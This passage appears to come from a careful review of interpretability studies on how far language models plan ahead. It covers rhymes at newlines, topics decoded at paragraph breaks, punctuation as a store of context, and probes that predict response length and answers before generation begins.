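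They also traced how Gemma2 9B uses the newline. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked at four places where this changed how a line continued. Then, in the unsteered model, they replaced the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, with those heads' outputs from the steered model. This alone recovered 59–93% of the change in preference between the two continuations. At every token of the second line, the two heads attend to both the newline and the first line's last word. But the information they retrieve makes a significant difference at only a few tokens, usually towards the end of the line.

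This makes Gemma2 9B look more like Qwen3 than the newline result suggests. In both models, attention heads attend to the end of the first line, and the rhyme has most of its influence late in the second line. The models differ in where they retrieve the information from. Gemma stores the rhyme at a boundary but doesn't seem to follow a complete outline of the next line from that point.

The rhyme can still occasionally affect an earlier word. In one example from Gemma3 27B, the second line began with "Now", and steering from words like "bee" to words like "night" changed the most probable next word from "it" to "all". Steering barely changed the overall probabilities at that point, and the larger differences came later in the line. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, or whether "all" had anything to do with the rhyme.

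In Haiku, the features at the newline represented particular words, such as "rabbit", that appear nowhere in the first line, which is evidence of more than a copied sound. Maar and colleagues looked for similar evidence in the Gemma models by steering at the newline towards "night" or "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", which ended the first line, so either would have been correct. Steering changed the frequency of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did.

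This suggests that the newline in these models represents the sound of the rhyme more clearly than it represents a particular word. But the experiment was small, with vectors from a handful of first lines and a test on only one. A vector for "night" could also make the second line darker in subject without representing "night" as its last word. Maar and colleagues suspect that larger models plan specific words better. That fits the effect Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported when they edited "rabbit" to "mouse" at the newline in Claude Opus 4.6.

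### Disputed results in smaller models

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports reproducing the planning-site result from Haiku in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are far smaller than the models where steering or patching at the newline works. According to Jacopin, six residual-stream methods fail to find the planning, and only cross-layer transcoders reveal it. If so, the negative results from probes and steering would be weak evidence about whether small models plan.

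The patching results are harder to dismiss because replacing the newline's activations in every layer also replaces whatever a transcoder could find in them. In the one-billion-parameter Llama, this produced the new rhyme in only 2% of completions. The findings could be compatible if boosting a feature far beyond its normal strength can redirect a model that doesn't ordinarily rely on it. In that case, boosting the feature would show that it can influence the rhyme, but not that the model uses it to plan.

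*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the search with cross-layer transcoders for open models and found no plan at the newline. Changing features there had no effect on the target rhyme for any pair tested. Interventions worked best near where the model outputs the rhyme. Random directions had a much smaller effect, but most of it was also near the output. Any intervention may work best there, so a peak at one position doesn't by itself show that the model plans at that position.

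This negative result also depends on the search method. Lindsey and colleagues traced a particular completion back to the features that had contributed to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* instead selected features that directly promote a rhyming word. This search would miss a plan that worked through other features, such as ones that represent the rhyme's sound and activate a word only later.

### Why preparing a rhyme may be hard to learn

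During pre-training, a model predicts each word of a poem from the poet's own preceding words. Those words already set up the rhyme, so the model can predict the last word well without having learned to build a line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan. They also suggest that training a model on its own text may increase that pressure, because the model then has to finish lines it set up badly.

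In Maar and colleagues' experiments, instruction-tuned models rhyme better than base models and score higher on the planning measures. But steering at the newline works in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These models must therefore have learned to use the newline for rhymes during pre-training, without having to continue lines they had written themselves.

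## Paragraph breaks and the content of the next paragraph

The text after a paragraph break is much longer than the line after a newline in a couplet, and the context may not determine any single word of it, whereas the couplet's line has to rhyme. Probes for exact words fail over that distance, but a model could still represent the new paragraph's subject or how it will open. Many models write the break as a single double-newline token, so researchers can look for this information at one position.

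### Transplanting a paragraph break

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, tested whether the double newline between two paragraphs carries information about the second in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model write two short paragraphs on two topics, 50 times for each of 20 pairs of topics, giving 1,000 texts. From each text, they copied the activations of every layer at the double newline into a prompt that contained only a double newline, and let the model continue. The new prompt held no other information about the topic, so any resemblance to the original second paragraph had to come from the copied activations.

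To measure how similar the two texts were, they embedded both and computed the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.214 with the transplant and 0.973 without it. Part of this difference is trivial, because the transplant includes the last layer, from which the model computes the next token, and so reveals how the paragraph starts. The researchers therefore also ran the model on the blank prompt followed by the first one or two tokens of the original paragraph. The distance fell to 0.616 with one token and to 0.303 with two, which is still slightly higher than with the transplant.

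A t-test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the difference between the transplant and two revealed tokens. This overstates the certainty, because the test treats the 1,000 texts as independent although they cover only 20 pairs of topics.

Revealing two tokens probably works so well because these paragraphs tend to name their topic immediately. When the researchers informally tried more complex topics, the transplants recovered only part of them. For "Alternative energy storage", all three continuations they show begin "Alternative energy sources" and go on to solar panels and wind. For "Astrophysics recent findings", the continuations mention recent advancements or research, but in artificial intelligence rather than astrophysics. In these cases, the break seems to have supplied a word or two, and the model filled in a more familiar subject.

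### Two decoders for more varied texts

Pochinkov also led *Parascopes*, which extends the method to a much wider range of documents. Llama 3.2 3B generated up to a million texts from prompts based on educational web pages. Another model had turned the pages into requests for a type of document with a title, a vague list of topics and a rough length. The researchers split the texts at every double newline, which gave about ten million paragraphs.

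Their first decoder is the same transplant as before, and the model writes up to 128 tokens from it. The second is a linear map that predicts a text embedding, in this case a vector of 1,024 numbers from a model called SONAR:

ê = W · r

where r contains the normalised outputs of the attention and MLP parts at the break, taken from the last 12 of the model's 28 layers, and ê is the predicted SONAR vector of the next paragraph. They trained W on 100,000 examples, and SONAR's decoder then wrote out the predictions as text.

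For comparison, the researchers used a cheat-k baseline, in which the model continues from only the first k tokens of the true paragraph. This generalises the earlier study's use of revealed tokens. They left out paragraphs where k tokens would have been more than half of the text. As an upper reference point, they had the model write the paragraph again from the full context. The table compares each kind of text with the true paragraph. The first column of figures uses an embedding model, and the other two use GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

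| Text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Regenerated from the full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Encoding the true paragraph with SONAR and decoding it again scores 0.94, so SONAR itself loses little. With a different embedding model, the scores fall to 0.33 for the transplant, 0.51 for the linear map and 0.44 for five revealed tokens. Their order stays the same, but the transplant's lead over an unrelated paragraph depends on the similarity measure.

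The two decoders fail in different ways. One original paragraph recommends understanding migraine triggers as a first step towards managing the symptoms. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about understanding migraine disorders, while the transplant produced fluent, similar advice about sleep. Another original paragraph describes a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015. The linear map's output placed the conference in Cologne in 2019, while the transplant produced "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]". In both cases, the transplant recovered the kind of paragraph but not its details.

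The two decoders' scores for the same paragraph are only moderately correlated (Kendall's τ = 0.43, where 1 would mean that both rank the paragraphs identically). Each decoder therefore probably misses information that the other recovers, and neither score measures everything the activation contains. A larger, nonlinear version of the map did no better than the linear one.

### What five revealed tokens are worth

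Pochinkov and colleagues describe their results as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. A decoder that matches the five-token baseline has recovered about as much about the whole paragraph as its first five tokens reveal, which doesn't mean the model plans five tokens ahead. Those tokens can be enough to guess what the paragraph is about, because opening words often name the subject. The decoder may have recovered none of the paragraph's actual words, so the result doesn't conflict with Ma and Rui's finding that probes could not predict a token eight positions ahead in ordinary text.

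The equivalence also depends on the property. The linear map scores 76% on the subject, compared with 51% for ten revealed tokens, but it does much worse than five revealed tokens on details with supporting facts.

Pochinkov and colleagues point out that embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text. In their data, similarity to the true paragraph hardly improves between 20 and 100 revealed tokens. This may be because 20 tokens determine most of a paragraph's content, or because the embeddings barely reflect the rest. In the second case, a decoder that recovered only the opening would appear to have recovered the whole paragraph, and the transplant gets help with the opening from the last layer. Scoring the texts again without their first sentences would show how much this matters.

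More seriously, none of the weaker baselines has access to the preceding text. If a document is about migraines, its next paragraph is probably about migraines too, so a decoder that only recovers "migraines" from a summary of the document will seem to predict the next paragraph. Splitting at double newlines makes this worse, since a heading then counts as a paragraph. After the heading "Migraine triggers", the subject of the next paragraph is already in the text.

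A suitable baseline would predict the next paragraph's embedding from the prompt and the previous paragraph, without any activations. Until someone runs it, the scores on these documents show only that activations at the break contain information that helps predict the next paragraph, and a good summary of the earlier text would also contain such information.

The earlier study is less open to this objection because its two paragraphs were about different topics, but its setting may have been unusually easy. The transplant reached a similarity of 0.79 there (1 minus the distance of 0.214) and 0.33 on the varied documents, with what appears to be the same embedding model. The two experiments used different language models and different texts, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

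### When the next topic becomes readable

To find out when the information appears, Pochinkov and colleagues again used Gemma 2 9B and pairs of assigned topics. Llama 3 merges a full stop and the double newline after it into one token, while Gemma keeps them as separate tokens. The researchers applied the transplant to each token from ten before the break to ten after it, generated 64 continuations from each position, and compared these with the original paragraphs.

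In one text, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture. Continuations from tokens before the break had a similarity of 0.05–0.15 to the architecture paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.50–0.60 at the break and 0.70–0.80 after it. Over the same positions, similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from 0.45–0.55 to 0.20–0.30 and then to 0.10–0.20. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The last figure is expected because by then the model has started writing about the new topic.

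The model could represent the next topic before the break despite the low score there. If we transplant an activation from the middle of a sentence, the model tends to continue that sentence, so it may not write about the next topic within 128 tokens. A probe trained to identify the second topic at each token would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes next.

The full stop just before the break is a fairer test. The next token is the double newline, and the model would then start the new paragraph. If the full stop's activation represented the new paragraph's topic in a form the model could use, we would expect the continuation to show it. However, *Parascopes* reports that the topic becomes prominent only at the newline, which suggests that the full stop, at least, contains little about it.

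However, the prompt had named both topics, so the second was predictable from the text at every point in the first paragraph. The step in the scores therefore fits a model that retrieves the next topic from the prompt when that topic is needed.

### Inserting a break too early

The timing test can't show whether the double newline itself causes the next topic to appear in the activation. The model might bring in that topic whenever it finishes the first one, which happens to be at the newline. To separate these possibilities, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced other tokens near the break with a double newline and applied the transplant there. The table compares the results with those from the unaltered texts. All figures are similarities to the original second paragraph.

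| Position | Unaltered text | Double newline inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.12 (average) | 0.45 (five tokens before) |
| At the break | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| After the break | 0.65 (average) | 0.31 (five tokens after) |

A double newline five tokens early usually cuts the first paragraph off in the middle of a sentence. Even so, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. Information about the second paragraph can therefore appear before the first one is finished, and the double newline can produce most of this effect even in the wrong place.

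The two figures in the middle row, 0.48 and 0.62, should agree, since the text at the natural break is the same in both tests. If the spreads that *Parascopes* reports are standard deviations across the 20 pairs, this difference is too large to be chance, and the tests probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe. Small differences between the two columns therefore mean little. The gap between 0.45 and 0.12 is more than twice as large as the gap between 0.48 and 0.62, so it probably reflects a real effect of the newline.

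In the second column, the drop from 0.62 to 0.45 suggests that the position of the break matters too. A break in the middle of a sentence is weaker evidence that the first topic is finished. The results also varied a lot between tokens, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a double newline can cause the model to form a plan in certain cases but doesn't in general.

Five tokens into the second paragraph, an ordinary token leads to text about the second topic, but an inserted double newline lowers the similarity to 0.31. Before that paragraph, a double newline has the opposite effect and makes the model turn to the second topic sooner. One explanation is that the newline makes the model move on to the next item in the prompt. Once the second paragraph has started, no items are left, so the continuation could be about almost anything.

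### The layers that later tokens read

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested which layers carry the topic. They used two versions of a prompt that asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the activations of all 42 layers at the paragraph break in each version. They then combined the activations of layers 1 to K from one version with those of the remaining layers from the other, transplanted each combination, and checked which topic the model wrote about as K increased.

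Changing the source of the first 25 layers shifted the similarity by less than 0.05. Between layers 25 and 35, the shift was 0.15 to 0.25. The similarity shifted by about another 0.1 at the last layer, which they attribute to that layer's direct effect on the first token. They conclude that the layers between 60% and 80% of the way through the model are the most relevant to planning.

The transplant overwrites the whole residual stream at the break in every layer, so nothing the model computes there in one layer carries over to the next. Later tokens can still attend to the break in every layer, where they receive the transplanted activations. The experiment therefore shows in which layers later tokens read the topic from the break, but the topic may have reached the break several layers earlier in the original run.

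This fits what Maar and colleagues found for couplets in the same model, where the two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the newline to later tokens are in layers 30 and 31. The agreement is suggestive, but the paragraph result comes from one pair of topics. It also relies on the best match among 64 continuations, which shows what the activations can lead to but may overstate how often they do.

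### A plan formed at the break, or a topic looked up there

The step in the timing test can be interpreted in two ways. The model may form a plan at the break by working out something about the new paragraph that isn't already in the context, such as which aspects of Mayan architecture to cover. Or the double newline may prompt attention heads to find the next topic in the instructions and copy it to the break.

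Copying is enough to explain most of the results. It requires only that the model can identify the next topic, which it can do before the first paragraph is complete, so copying would still work when the break comes five tokens early. If the heads copied only part of the phrase, that would also explain why transplants of more complex topics recovered only a word or two. The weights of the linear map are slightly larger for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, as we would expect if the topic arrives through attention, but the difference is smaller than the spread between layers.

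These experiments provide no evidence of content beyond a topic, a typical opening and a type of paragraph, but they don't rule out a plan. A model could copy the topic to the break and also work out how to begin the next paragraph. The early break would leave both intact if the opening didn't depend on how the first paragraph ended.

A copied topic would still count as a plan if the new paragraph depended on the copy. The transplants can't show that it does, because the blank prompt gives the model nothing else to use. In the original run, every token of the second paragraph can also attend to the instructions, so the model may not use the copy, just as most models didn't use the newline when Ma and Rui replaced only its activations in couplets.

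The same test would work for paragraphs. We could leave the request for a paragraph about monster trucks in the context and replace only the activations at the break with those from the kidney disease version. If the model then wrote about kidney disease, the paragraph's topic would depend on the activations at the break. If it still wrote about monster trucks, the information at the break would be redundant, at least when it conflicts with the instructions. Neither study by Pochinkov and colleagues includes this test, and *Parascopes* does not establish how much the decoded information affects what the model writes.

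*Extracting Paragraphs* reports that, averaged over all heads and layers, tokens attend almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. This seems to support a role for the break, because if it held without exception, the second topic would have to reach the new paragraph through the break or the first few tokens after it. But a few heads that fetch the topic from the instructions would barely affect the average. The analysis also covers only the tokens around the change of topic, where we would expect attention to be mostly local anyway.

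### Punctuation as a store of earlier text

Double newlines might also be informative because models use boundary tokens to store summaries of what came before. There is good evidence that some models do this with punctuation.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very", which depends on what the story said about John. Attention heads could get this information from the word "hates", but they attended mainly to the comma at the end of the phrase.

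To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers used activation patching to swap "loves" and "hates", holding the model's attention weights fixed so that it couldn't respond by attending to other tokens. Swapping the information at the commas alone lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 37%. Swapping it in the phrases before the commas, while leaving the commas unchanged, lowered the preference by 38%, and swapping it in both places lowered the preference by 75%. The commas were about as important as the phrases they end, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own.

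The model relied more on these stores when the information was further back. Tigges and colleagues ended the phrases with full stops and added irrelevant text after them. With no added text, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases, and with 22 added tokens they had 1.15 times the effect.

The effect also appears in real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from its activations. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points when they removed it at every token and by 18 points when they removed it only at commas. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture how models represent sentiment. The finding about commas doesn't depend on a single direction, because replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average one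 lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can rely on such stores alone for distant text in general. They let each token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attend only to the first few tokens, the last 256, and separators such as punctuation marks and newlines. Without retraining, the model scored 77.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.8% with full attention. When they also removed the distant separators, it scored 69.7%. Extending the window of recent tokens to 380, to keep about as much text as the version with separators, raised this only to 70.9%.

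This doesn't show that the separators summarised the problems the model was solving, because each prompt contained eight worked examples followed by the actual question, and the question would usually fit within the last 256 tokens. The separators only had to preserve whatever the model takes from the examples. Chen and colleagues have other evidence that separators store content. A version of the model that could attend to distant separators usually found a specific sentence hidden in a long text, while a version without them failed. A variant that kept tokens at regular intervals also did much worse than one that kept separators.

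Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured stored context more directly. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token, and scored token i by

C = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | e)

where e is a vector computed from the token's activations in all layers. A low C means that the decoder found the earlier text easy to reconstruct. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest values in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, and nouns had some of the highest. Removing punctuation from the input lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test with long texts from 38.8% to 35.9%. That drop is weaker evidence, since a text without punctuation is also harder to understand and unlike most of what the model saw in training.

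The result for "the" complicates the idea that boundaries have a special role, because a determiner doesn't mark a boundary. Its activation may contain more information about the context because the word means little by itself, and the same could be true of a comma or newline.

High attention to a token is also poor evidence that the token stores anything. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. Many heads then attend to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink, and punctuation can also be a sink. Interventions such as those of Tigges and colleagues are more informative because they show how changing the token's content affects the output.

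Not every model uses punctuation in this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set activations to zero in one layer at a time. They called punctuation necessary in a layer if the model failed without that layer's activations at full stops and question marks, and sufficient if the model still succeeded with only those activations. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of a Gemma model's.

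Even the result for GPT-2 may have more than one cause. The question mark was sufficient by itself in the last five layers, but in the example given it is also the last token of the prompt. In late layers, the information a model needs for its answer has usually accumulated at the last token, whatever that token is.

Chauhan and colleagues' test of the first full stop avoids this problem. They replaced its activation with one from a different list of facts and asked about a fact from that list. In GPT-2, this worked best in layer 4, where replacing the whole first sentence had almost stopped working. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in the DeepSeek model, where about 60% of answers followed the replaced full stop, compared with about 20% in other layers. In Gemma, the replacement had a negligible effect. GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model thus seem to move information from the sentence to its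 full stop in the early layers, much as Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme to the newline. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because it has a longer context window or because it learned from a larger model, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Telling a summary from a forecast

These studies of punctuation all concern text the model has already processed. The model can use sentiment stored at a comma when it processes later tokens, but that sentiment describes the phrase before the comma. Similarly, a decoder that recovers preceding text measures memory. A representation of upcoming text has to identify what the model is about to write, and a summary of earlier text may not do that.

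Stored information about past text is hard to distinguish from stored information about upcoming text when the two texts are similar, as they are within most documents. The pairs of different topics come closer to separating them. Transplanting activations from the double newline after the blockchain paragraph produced text closer to the next paragraph, on Mayan architecture. A summary of only the previous paragraph can't explain this, because it should have produced text about blockchain. A representation of the whole context, including the instructions, would contain both topics, so it would still have to mark the second as next. At least in this setting, the activation at the break represents upcoming text.

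A double newline could both pass a summary of the document to the next paragraph and represent that paragraph's topic. If later tokens use the summary, replacing the activation at the break would change the new paragraph even if the model had planned nothing. A patching experiment would therefore need two texts with the same history and different next topics. For instance, two prompts could differ only in the topic they request for the second paragraph, and the researchers could insert the same first paragraph after both.

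Such prompts would still name the topics, and in ordinary prose nobody tells the model what each paragraph should be about. To study that case, one could let a model write essays from a title alone and sample many continuations at each break to see how far the context determines the next topic. The useful breaks would be those where nearly all the continuations share a topic that neither the title nor the previous paragraph names. If a decoder could read that topic from the activation at the break, a lookup would be a much less likely explanation, and replacing the activation would show whether the next paragraph depends on it. Larger models would also be worth testing, since the paragraph experiments covered only models with 3 and 9 billion parameters.

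## What is settled before the response begins

At a paragraph break, most of what a model will write next has already been requested in the prompt or begun in earlier text. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the whole request but written nothing. If the response is settled by then, a decoder should be able to predict properties of the entire response from the model's representations at that point.

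### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six such properties. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. They generated responses by always selecting the most probable token, so each model had only one response to each prompt.

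| Property | Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Respond to general questions and instructions | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Story choice | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals |
| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options |
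| Confidence | Answer a difficult exam question | Whether the answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then give a verdict | Whether the verdict is right |

"Confidence" here means whether the model turns out to be right, which can differ from how certain it is. The story and final-answer tasks also extend only about a sentence ahead.

The probes were networks with one hidden layer, so they could compute slightly more than a linear probe. Their scores stopped improving at 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property, so small probes were enough. For length and reasoning steps, the table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the four models. A correlation of 1 means the probe ranked the responses in exactly the right order.

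| Property | Models | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Instruction-tuned | 0.80–0.85 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Length | Base | 0.41–0.64 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Reasoning steps | Instruction-tuned | 0.67–0.82 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.63–0.84 | 0.50–0.66 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models need fine-tuning to represent the structure of a response well. Their results support this for length but not for reasoning steps, where the base models did about as well as the tuned ones.

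In the other four tasks, the probes beat chance for both kinds of model, including on datasets the probes had not been trained on. Chance was 25% for the animals, 20% for the final answers, and 50% for the two tasks about correctness. The probes predicted length and reasoning steps best from the middle layers, and animals and final answers best from later layers. They predicted correctness about equally well from all but the first few layers.

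Length and story choice were also tested in models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models gave better predictions, but a larger model from one family did not reliably beat a smaller one from another.

When asked to predict their own response length or choice of animal, the models were far less accurate than the probes. The researchers interpret this as a gap between what models plan and what they can report. However, the probes had been trained on many labelled responses to predict token counts from activations, while the models had little or no practice at estimating those counts.

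### A dip in the middle of the response

For the animal and exam tasks, Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview, then focuses on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear.

The late rise could happen without a plan, because the outcome becomes easier to predict as the text goes on. For example, one model continued a story about a car by writing "a chatty parrot", and the word "chatty" already makes a parrot more likely than most other animals.

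The dip may come from how they trained the probes. To get more data, they cut responses off several tokens before the key information, such as the animal's name, and added the activations from those points. If most training examples came from the start of a response or from just before the key information, the probes would do worse in the middle even if the activations there were equally informative. Training a separate probe for each position would avoid this.

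The extra examples could also inflate the main results. Dong and colleagues kept each original response and its shortened versions in the same data split, which implies that the test set also contained shortened responses. If the label for a shortened response was the number of tokens left, a probe could reach a high correlation partly by detecting which responses were nearly finished.

The pattern seems different in long reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that, as the reasoning proceeds, linear probes get better at predicting whether the final answer will be correct.

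### Anticipating length and tracking it

A model can represent length by anticipating how long its response will be or by tracking how much it has written. A probe that predicts the final length at the first token must rely on anticipation or on the prompt, because there is nothing to track yet. At the last token, the amount written so far is the final length, so a probe could predict it from tracking alone.

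*LARFT* fits a linear regression at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the length of 100 responses from the activation at either the first or the last generated token. The predictions correlate strongly with the true length from layer 2 at the last token, but only from around layer 10 at the first. Tracking the length of a response therefore seems to need less processing than anticipating it. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) also studies tracking, by predicting from an activation how many generation steps the model has completed.

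The result at the first token is weak evidence of anticipation. The prompts asked for particular lengths, between 128 and 512 words, so the regression could have succeeded by recovering the requested length from the activation.

This also complicates the paper's claim that its training method improves planning. The method rewards a model for meeting the requested length and teaches it to count its own words. After this training, the first token predicted the final length better. But the average deviation from the requested length also fell, from 31% to 11% on the benchmark that supplied the prompts. A probe that read only the requested length would therefore have become more accurate too, even if the model represented nothing new. A better test would check whether the probe can predict which responses will be longer or shorter than requested.

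### An outline from the end of the prompt

A model could anticipate the length of its response without knowing what each part will contain, so Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole text. They took the documents that Llama 3.2 3B had written for their paragraph experiments and had a larger Llama model summarise each one in at most five numbered points. They then used the SONAR method from those experiments to train a linear map that predicts the outline's embedding from the activations at the newline after the prompt.

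GPT-4o-mini judged that 61% of the decoded outlines had at least a minor match in subject with the original, and 54% had at least a moderate one. Only 24% shared at least minimal detail with the original, which required just one shared concept. For paragraphs, the same kind of map had reached this threshold for detail in more than half of cases.

One original outline described Pacific coast waterfowl by region and named species that had increased or declined. The decoded version mentioned Pacific waterfowl, habitats and conservation but no species, and its points were out of order, numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 5. Another original was about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, but the decoded version was about "small-scale dinosaurs". A third, on student loans, became a list that kept repeating "Increased Expenditure".

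Pochinkov and colleagues consider two explanations: the model may not plan at this scale, or it may have a plan that a linear map can't decode. They favour the first because of their timing experiments, although those used a different model, Gemma 2 9B.

The subject scores suggest that the decoder was at least part of the problem. The model's prompt included the title and topics, and anyone who read them could have matched the subject in far more than 54% of cases. SONAR may also handle numbered lists badly, since it was designed for sentences, and the researchers report no check of how much information it loses on outlines. The low score for detail is therefore weak evidence that the model had no outline.

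### When the prompt makes the response predictable

Even a successful prediction may not show that the model has decided anything about the response, because the prompt alone can make some properties predictable. For example, anyone can roughly predict the length of the response to "Count down from 200 to 0". In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B such requests. A linear probe at the prompt's last token missed the actual length by 5 tokens on average, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. But the probe only had to find the starting number in the activation to make these predictions.

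Dong and colleagues address a narrower form of this objection. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could predict "oui" or "non" just by detecting French. They therefore had the models write an explanation before the answer, so that the first token would not reveal it. But the question can still reveal the answer. For example, one question is where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas".

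The final-answer result is still informative, because a tiny probe probably can't solve common-sense questions by itself. If the probe finds the right option, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to find it. But the activation may represent which option is correct rather than which one the model will choose. Testing the probe only on questions that the model later answers wrongly would show which of these it represents.

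We also need to know how well the prompt's text alone predicts each of the six properties. Dong and colleagues didn't test this, and neither did *LARFT* or Pochinkov and colleagues in the outline experiment. Merzouk and colleagues did, for Llama-3.1-8B's responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Way of predicting the length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 58.7 |
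| Regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the activations at the prompt's end | 42.3 |
| Estimated limit for any prediction from the prompt | 30.0–34.8 |

The regression on the prompt's text achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median. The other half could reflect an expectation the model has formed about its own response. It could also reflect a better understanding of the problem's difficulty, since harder problems need longer solutions and word count is a crude measure of difficulty.

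*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that make the second explanation more plausible. On the paper's own benchmark, a predictor that used activations had a 55% lower average error than a widely used one that read only the prompt's text. But the paper's method also predicted the length of responses by GPT-4 and Claude 2 better than competing methods did. Those models' activations aren't public, so the method must have used another model's activations, which can't contain GPT-4's or Claude 2's own representations of the upcoming response.

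As a control, researchers could take two models that often respond differently to the same prompts and predict each model's responses, first from its own activations and then from the other model's. If a model's own activations predicted its responses clearly better, a shared understanding of the prompt would not explain the difference.

### Different responses to the same prompt

Sampling several responses to one prompt shows how much is still open when the model starts to write. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every sample, so no probe there can tell the samples apart. Writing T for the response's length and x for the prompt:

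Var(T) = Var(E[T | x]) + E[Var(T | x)]

The first term is the variation in average response length between prompts, and the second is the variation in length among responses to the same prompt. A probe at the end of the prompt can explain only the first term.

Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each GSM8K test problem. On average, a response differed from the typical length for its prompt by 30.0 tokens if that response was included in calculating the typical length, or 34.8 if it was left out, which gives the limit in the last row of the table. Even a probe that extracted everything the prompt determines about length would still have more than half the error of guessing the median.

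Dong and colleagues chose the most probable token every time, which hides this variation. They acknowledge this and suggest training probes on the average of several samples or on the whole distribution. It would be useful to know how often ten samples from one prompt in their story task name the same animal. If the animals varied widely, the choice could not have been fixed before the response began.

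Even if every sampled response includes the same detail, the model may not have settled on it before responding. For example, ten essays about the government of Texas might all mention Austin, even if the model retrieves the name only when it reaches the sentence that includes it. Only an intervention at the end of the prompt could show that the response depends on what the model represents there.

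The expected length also changes while the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how many tokens remain. The first took the length estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. The second used a probe on the activation at every position. They tested three models on up to seven datasets each. The second method was better by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations and worse by more than a token in five. So in most cases, later activations contain information about length that the initial estimate lacks.

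Steering gives some evidence that the length representation can affect the response. Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which changed the average GSM8K response from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. They added it at every position during generation, so the result doesn't show that the estimate at the prompt's end matters. They also didn't compare this with adding a random direction, a control used in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) for steering yes-or-no answers. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model normally uses the estimate.

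### Which properties are in place

The approximate length of a response and the number of reasoning steps are both predictable before the first token. The number of steps is the only aspect of format that these experiments test directly. The general subject is also predictable, mostly because the prompt states it. Probes can predict some final answers better than chance, but others emerge only during the reasoning. Length is the only property for which anyone has compared activations with both the prompt's text and repeated samples as predictors, and the full comparison covers one model and one dataset.

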